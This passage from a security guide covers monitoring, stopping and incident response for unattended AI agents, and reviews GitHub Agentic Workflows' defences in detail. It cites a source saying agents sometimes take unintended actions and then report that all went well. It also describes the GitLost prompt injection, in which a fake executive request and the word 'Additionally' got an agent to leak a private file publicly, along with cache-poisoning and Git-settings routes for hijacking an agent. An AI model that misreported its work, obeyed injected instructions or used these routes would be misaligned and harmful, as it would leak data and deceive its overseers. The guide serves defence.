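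Automatic stops can be worthwhile even when many alerts are false, if stopping is cheap. Suppose a hostile run costs £1,000 on average, and wrongly stopping a harmless one costs £1 because the work only has to wait until morning. Stopping on every alert then saves money if more than about 0.1 per cent of alerts are real, and even the first detector in the table meets that threshold. If a customer is waiting and a wrongful stop costs £50, more than about 5 per cent of alerts must be real.

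Few alerts should wake someone, because doing so is disruptive. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10 per cent of one customer engineering team's session transcripts included a refusal by auto mode. At that rate, calling someone for every run with a refusal would mean about 1,000 calls a day for a system with 10,000 daily runs.

These responses would suit an unattended job whose changes wait for a check before they take effect:

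| Alert | What the software does | When a person looks |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a decoy credential | Ends the run, blocks its credentials and pauses the trigger | Immediately |
| Tool or site outside the policy | Refuses the request, and ends the run after three refusals | Same day |
| Limit on spending or changes reached | Ends the run | Same day |
| Unusual counts or timing | Holds the run's changes | Next working day |
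| Second model finds the run suspicious | Holds the run's changes | Next working day |
| Alerts from several runs within an hour | Pauses the trigger | Immediately |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This is a milder response than ending the run.

An attacker may trigger alerts on purpose to shut the job down. A stop should therefore affect as little as possible and be easy to reverse. Ghifiardi's service blocked only the client that had used the decoy, and only for 15 minutes. For a public triage job, the software could first stop accepting issues from the account involved, and pause the whole job only if alerts continue from other accounts.

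### Stops that do not depend on the agent

A hijacked agent may ignore a message telling it to stop, because the message is only more text for the model. The operator needs controls outside the agent's machine, under an account the agent cannot use.

- **Disabling the trigger** prevents new runs. Runs that are already under way or waiting in a queue continue, so the operator has to cancel those separately.
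- **Revoking credentials** also defeats copies that an attacker has taken elsewhere. It fails if a service relies on an old permission check.
- **Cutting the network** stops data from leaving but keeps the machine's memory and disk intact for investigators. A customer can't do this to an agent on a provider's servers and has to disconnect its accounts instead.
- **Exhausting the budget** makes the proxy refuse the next model call, which ends the agent's loop even if nobody is awake. A program that the agent has already started can carry on without the model, as the attacker's script could at Cline.

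Each of these controls has a gap that another covers, so a serious alert should set off several at once.

Ghifiardi tested an automatic stop on a cloud server. An attacking client with a valid access token tried to log in to a decoy service. The decoy's alert made the real service revoke the client's access, and the client's next request failed no more than 303 milliseconds after the login attempt began. Another client completed all 100 of its requests. This was one measurement in a small laboratory, but it suggests that a stop can cut off one client quickly without interrupting another.

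Stop commands need protection too, or a hijacked agent could use them to shut down other jobs. Ghifiardi's service accepted only signed messages less than 30 seconds old and rejected copies of earlier ones. Commands to resume work need at least as much protection.

### Jobs that fail silently

A scheduled agent may stop running because a credential expired or someone disabled its trigger. It then produces no traces or alerts, which looks the same as a night without incidents. An attacker can also cause this, for example by using up the job's daily allowance before a genuine report arrives.

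The usual remedy is a separate monitor that raises an alert if it receives no message from the job by a fixed time. If a triage job starts at 02:00 and has a five-minute limit, the monitor might wait until 02:15. It should run on a different system from the job, so that one failure cannot stop both. The job should send a message even on nights with no new issues, saying that it ran and found nothing.

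The agent shouldn't send this message itself. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, tells ITPro that an agent sometimes takes an unintended action and then reports that everything went fine.

For the triage job, a short program can count the issues that arrived on GitHub and those that now have a label, and send the message only if the numbers match. An agent could pass this check by labelling every issue "question", so the operator can also add a test issue with a known correct label each night. The program checks the label the agent gave the test issue, then removes the issue.

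Statistical detectors can help detect less obvious failures. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a system that used 16 features of each trace and caught up to 98 per cent of silent failures. For a single job with a clear result, checking the result directly is simpler and easier to trust.

### The response, in order

When an alert is real, or nobody can quickly rule it out, the person on call should be allowed to start these steps without asking a manager. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after the alert in June.

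1. **Stop the triggers.** Disable the job, cancel its queued runs and cut the network of any run still under way. Pause every other job that reads what the agent writes, because a scheduled job may pick up altered files within hours.
2. **Preserve the traces.** Copy the logs, the saved inputs and the contents of caches, memory and queues to storage that the affected accounts can't change. Suspend automatic deletion. If the machine still exists, save its disk and, where possible, its memory before shutting it down. If an attacker is actively using a stolen credential, revoke it before finishing the copies.
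3. **Revoke the credentials and test them.** Include every credential the run could have reached, not only those it used. Then send a harmless request with each old credential and confirm that the service refuses it, which would have exposed Cline's mix-up of tokens.
4. **Clear the caches and memory.** Delete the build caches, and restore notes, task lists and instruction files from copies made before the first hostile run. Give the jobs new credentials only after this step. Otherwise a poisoned cache could leak the new ones too.
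5. **Examine every later job that used the agent's output.** Search for the run's identifier in later traces, then repeat the search for each job it turns up. Check published results as well. adnanthekhan quotes Cline's account of matching every release of its editor extension to a tagged version of the source code.
6. **Notify those affected.** Say what happened and when, which data or systems were involved and what the recipient should do. The first message can go out before the investigation ends, as long as it separates what the operator knows from what it suspects. Laws and contracts may set deadlines, which the operator should look up in advance.

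The job should restart only after the operator has removed the permission or fixed the fault that made the damage possible. The operator then adds the attack to the launch test as a new case. For the first few days after the restart, a person can approve the agent's changes before they take effect.

### A drill and an address for outside reports

The agencies recommend testing response plans regularly but give no order of steps or target times. A small team could start with these targets, counted from the first alert:

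| Step | Target | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The software ends the run and blocks its credentials | 1 minute | The run's next request fails |
| The person on call responds | 15 minutes | Time of the reply |
| The triggers are off | 20 minutes | A new test issue starts no run |
| The traces are safe | 45 minutes | A colleague can open the copies |
| The old credentials no longer work | 1 hour | A request with each one fails |
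| The caches and memory are clean | 3 hours | A marker planted for the drill is gone |
| The team has a list of later jobs | 8 hours | It includes a job that read the marker |
| A first notice is ready | 24 hours | Someone outside the team understands it |

The early targets are short because other jobs keep running. Cline's nightly release started at about 2 a.m. UTC, so if an attacker had poisoned the cache at midnight, responders would have had about two hours to act.

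For the drill, a colleague triggers a copy of the agent to use a decoy credential and plants a harmless marker in the copy's storage. The copy otherwise runs on test credentials but sends its alerts through the real system. The person on call knows that a drill will happen that month but not when. At least one drill a year should be at night, and another while the person who built the agent is away, since that person often knows things that nobody has written down. Practising a false alarm is also useful, because a team that finds it hard to restart a job will hesitate to stop it.

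Operators will learn of some incidents only from outsiders. Hugging Face and the administrator of the German wiki noticed OpenAI's agents before OpenAI acted, and Khan's private reports to Cline went unanswered for weeks. An operator should publish an address for such reports and make sure that every message reaches at least two people with authority to stop the job. A monthly test message from an outside account will show whether anyone reads them. Where possible, the agent's web requests should include the address, so that the owner of a site it disturbs knows whom to contact.

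The inbox is also untrusted input. If an agent sorts it, an attacker could tell the agent to discard the report that would expose him. The agent may suggest an order for the messages, but it should have no way to close or delete them.

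## A complete design examined: GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs unattended agents on code repositories. GitHub released it as a public preview on 11 June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). It combines many of the limits an operator would otherwise have to assemble separately, including a credential proxy, a network allowlist, staged writes and a log at each boundary. GitHub Next built its seven-label triage agent on this system.

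GitHub explained the security design in March 2026 and has changed it several times since. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft last revised on 1 October, covers how an agent's proposed changes reach a repository. Its older *Security Architecture* page describes the rest of the design.

### A design that expects the agent to misbehave

GitHub assumes that an attacker may take complete control of the agent's container and use every privilege it has. The attacker may try to read other programs' memory, open unintended connections, or misuse permitted ones. The threat model leaves out attacks on hardware and cryptography. It also leaves out covert channels, which carry data through something not meant for that purpose, such as download counts on Hugging Face.

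The defences form three layers:

| Layer | What it controls | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate: the virtual machine, its kernel, the containers, and a trusted firewall, model proxy and tool gateway | Which memory, files and connections each program can reach | A flaw in any of these parts |
| Configuration | Which programs start, how they connect and which tokens each one gets | A setting that allows too much |
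| Planning | The order of the stages and what each may pass to the next | A missing or overly permissive stage |

Planning is the top layer, and each layer below it limits the damage if one above fails. However, the lower layers can't correct a bad setting. The firewall enforces whatever allowlist the author wrote, even one that is far too long.

### One run through the system

Each workflow is a file containing the agent's instructions in ordinary prose, below a block of settings for the trigger, permissions, allowed sites and permitted kinds of change. A compiler turns this file into a normal GitHub Actions job. The compiler rejects invalid settings and pins third-party components to exact versions. In strict mode, it also rejects any workflow that gives the agent write permission or uses a wildcard in its list of allowed sites. The compiled file includes a hash of the settings so that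 the system can detect later tampering.

Suppose a stranger opens an issue on a public project that uses such a workflow for triage. One job checks whether that person may start the run, but a public triage workflow has to admit everyone. The next job cleans the issue's text by disabling mentions that would notify people, removing links to sites that aren't on an allowlist and turning HTML tags into text in parentheses. The words in a hidden HTML comment remain after its brackets are removed, so the model can still follow an instruction inside it.

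The agent then starts in a container with read-only access to the repository. In March, GitHub said it wanted agents to have no access to secrets, but the October specification lets the agent hold a read-only token. That token reveals little on a public repository but could expose the code in a private one.

For coding agents that support this arrangement, the proxy keeps the model provider's key out of the container. GitHub warns workflow authors not to rely on the proxy to authenticate code already running beside the agent. An attacker's program running there may therefore be able to run up the model bill without seeing the key.

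The agent reaches its tools through a gateway, which starts each tool server in its own container, blocks operations the workflow's author did not list, and filters what the tools return. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that one component labels each item by its author's role and by whether it is part of the merged code, and another removes items below the required level. On public repositories, the default admits only material from owners, members and collaborators, so a triage workflow needs a lower setting. GitHub describes this filter as acting on tool calls, but the text of the triggering issue can reach the agent through the cleaning job instead, so the filter may not cover it.

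A firewall limits web traffic to a list of permitted domains. The workflow's author can add ready-made groups of domains, such as the sites that supply Python or Node packages, though strangers can publish packages on those sites.

To label an issue, the agent calls a tool that checks the format of the request and adds a line to a file. After the agent exits, a threat check examines the proposed changes. Another job, which has write permission, then processes them in a fixed order. It checks their format and number, cleans the text, removes links to unlisted sites and confirms the target repository before it contacts GitHub. If the workflow's author allowed three new issues and the agent requested four, the job rejects all four.

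These limits apply to each run separately, so the author needs a daily cap as well.

Since 12 September, the specification has required the job to get the number of the issue it labels from the event that started the run. The author can instead set a fixed number or choose a wildcard, which lets the agent pick the issue. GitHub Next's triage agent works through every unlabelled issue, so it would apparently need the wildcard.

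The firewall records destinations, the proxy records model requests, and the gateway records tool calls. GitHub also logs sensitive actions inside the container, such as reading environment variables. Before the system saves its files, it replaces exact copies of known secrets with their first three characters followed by asterisks. This would miss an encoded secret, as Copilot Agent's scanner did.

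### What happens when the threat check finds something

The threat check is a second run of a language model. It reads the proposed changes, any code patch and the workflow's instructions, and reports whether it found a prompt injection, a leaked secret or malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the check runs by default, but the workflow's author can switch it off or add conventional scanners. It normally uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misleads the agent may also mislead the check. GitHub's descriptions of the check give no rates for missed attacks or false alarms.

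The two older pages describe a check that blocks every change if it finds a threat or fails to finish. The October specification also has a warn mode, which treats each kind of change differently:

| Proposed change | Result in warn mode |
|---|---|
| New issue, comment or pull request | Goes ahead with a prominent warning |
| New code for an existing pull request | Becomes a separate pull request with a warning |
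| Label, merge, or closing an issue | Does not go ahead |

In warn mode, the system withholds a suspicious label, which a maintainer could correct in seconds, but posts a comment that may contain a stolen key. The warning is useful on proposed code, because a person can review the code before merging it, but on a public comment it comes too late to prevent a leak. The specification's rules for warn mode do not state whether it is the default, so workflow authors should check before launch.

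### The Cline attack against this design

The table shows how GitHub's design would affect each step of the Cline attack, assuming a public triage workflow with a shell.

| Step | What the design does | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue starts the agent | Checks the person's role | Public triage has to admit strangers |
| The title acts as an instruction | Cleans the text | Plain-English instructions remain, and so do GitHub addresses, which the link filter allows |
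| The agent installs a package from GitHub | Blocks sites that are not on the firewall's list | Whether the default list permits this download |
| The package's script runs | Confines it to a container without write permission or the model key | It can read whatever the agent can read |
| The script alters the build cache | Separates the container from the memory of other programs | Whether any route to the build cache remains |
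| The nightly job restores the cache | Nothing, because this is a separate job | The author must keep shared caches out of release jobs |
| The thief publishes with a stolen token | Nothing | Token limits, rotation and the registry's own checks |

The substrate layer gives the strongest protection. At Cline, the install script ran on the same machine as the job's credentials and was not isolated from them. In GitHub's design, the script would run in a container, and the planning layer would have given the permission to change issues only to a later job. The threat check would probably not catch a poisoned cache, because it examines only proposed changes.

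It is less certain that the container would also protect the build cache. The container should prevent Khan's tool from reading the memory where the runner keeps the job's runtime token. But it also receives some of the machine's environment variables, and the token could be among them. GitHub gives a user name and a search path as examples of these variables but doesn't provide a full list.

A hijacked agent could also get altered files into the cache without a token. A workflow's author can add ordinary steps around the agent, including one that saves downloaded packages at the end of the job. For agents that need the machine's own compilers and tools, GitHub's design can make the home directory, where npm normally keeps its downloads, writable from inside the container. The agent could alter those downloads, and the author's trusted step would then save them to the cache. GitHub's June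 change to cache tokens should block that save when a stranger's issue starts the run, but a scheduled run keeps write access.

#### The agent's own memory

The specification's section on cache integrity covers the notes an agent keeps between runs, not ordinary build caches. It sorts runs into four trust levels, from merged code down to workflows with no policy on whose content they accept. Each level writes to its own branch of a small Git repository inside the cache. A run can read notes from its own level and higher ones, so a low-trust run should not be able to influence a high-trust one.

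This arrangement has some weak points:

- When a run finds no saved notes at its own level, its last fallback accepts any cache whose name starts with "memory-". Read literally, that includes caches from less trusted runs. Only the branches inside the cache then keep the levels apart, and GitHub acknowledges that an attacker who controls the runner could alter them.
- Notes from before the new system go onto the most trusted branch, although nobody recorded where they came from. An operator who upgrades should delete them first.
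- In the job order that GitHub gives, the agent's job saves its cache before the threat check starts. A run whose changes the check blocks could still leave altered notes for the next one.

### GitLost

In July 2026 Noma Security, an AI security company, disclosed GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) calls it a critical vulnerability. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the tested workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

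Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a vice-president of sales. In one item, they asked what a private repository's README file contained. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*.

The agent had permission both to read the private file and to post the kind of comment it posted, so the attack did not need to break the container, the firewall or the limits on writing. The workflow had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, and read-only access does not protect against an attacker who only wants to read. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* blames excessive permissions together with a guardrail that the researchers could get past with the right wording. That seems fair, although a system built to withstand a hijacked agent should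 make this combination hard to create by accident.

The guardrail failed when the researchers added the word "Additionally", which led the model to reframe its answer instead of refusing. The Next Web does not mention whether the separate threat check was running. It is also unclear why the default filter on strangers' content did not hide the issue. The workflow may have used a lower setting, or the text may have arrived with the event instead of through a tool.

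Noma's research lead said an attacker only had to open an issue and wait. With the trigger InfoQ describes, a person or an automated process also had to assign the issue. This is a small obstacle if the project routinely assigns every new issue.

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing and proposed a warning in the documentation. GitHub had not added the warning when The Next Web wrote its report. On 29 September, about twelve weeks after the disclosure, GitHub added private-to-public leaks to the specification's list of threats. By default, the gateway must now restrict public destinations when a workflow can process private data. A workflow's author can turn this off, except in strict mode. The changelog entry does not mention GitLost. The new rule as written should stop that attack, but someone would have to repeat Noma's test to confirm it.

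### Other gaps GitHub has addressed

The specification's changelog shows several places where the agent had more influence over the privileged side than the basic design suggests. In August GitHub required the system to check each request before passing it to the job with write permission, and to strip any field that the author's settings did not declare. It also stopped agents from naming an existing comment for that job to reuse, unless the author had approved the comment's number in advance.

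On 23 September GitHub described a more serious route of attack. The agent can write to the project's working folder, and a process that holds a GitHub token later runs Git commands there. A hijacked agent could create a folder that looked like a different repository, or plant Git settings intended to run a program inside the process with the token. The new rules require that process to check a list from the compiler first, and limit what it may read from any folder not on the list.

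The separation is also less complete than the specification's diagram suggests. In the diagram, the tool server beside the agent has no access to GitHub, but in the description of the September threat, that server has a token and uploads code.

### What the design costs

Whoever writes a workflow has to choose its trigger, trust level, allowed sites, tools and permitted changes, then compile the file. This is quick for an agent that only labels issues. A coding agent needs compilers and package sites, and GitHub notes that many such agents break in a simple container. A more permissive mode fixes this but gives them access to more of the machine.

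The threat check can also add to the cost of each run, because it normally makes its own call to a model. ITdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management* reported during the earlier technical preview that a run with Copilot typically used two premium requests, GitHub's billing unit for Copilot. Prices may have changed since.

Staged writes rule out tasks in which the agent must see the result of one change before making the next. Within a single run, the agent cannot post a question and wait for the answer, or push code and respond to the results of the project's tests. It can, however, use placeholder numbers to link two new issues before either exists.

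Human review is now partly the workflow author's choice. ITdaily reported that the system never merged an agent's pull requests automatically. The October specification lists merging as a possible output, so a workflow author who enables it may remove the last point at which a person would read the code.

Most of what is public about the system's security comes from GitHub. The specification rates many defences as highly effective without reporting measurements. It still refers to five main threats although it now lists eight, and one diagram shows the agent with no network access while other pages describe a list of allowed sites. It also contains a leftover drafting note that reads "due to length limits, I'll create the file now". These signs of hasty editing don't prove that the software is weak, but they are a reason to test it before relying on the document.

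GitLost appears to be the only published outside test, and it didn't cover the containers or the firewall. The most important open question is whether code running in the agent's container can read the runtime token, alter the saved packages or write to the build cache. An operator can check this by running a short script in place of the agent, in a test repository with dummy credentials. The check needs two runs, one triggered by a new issue and one by a schedule, because the two triggers have different cache rights.
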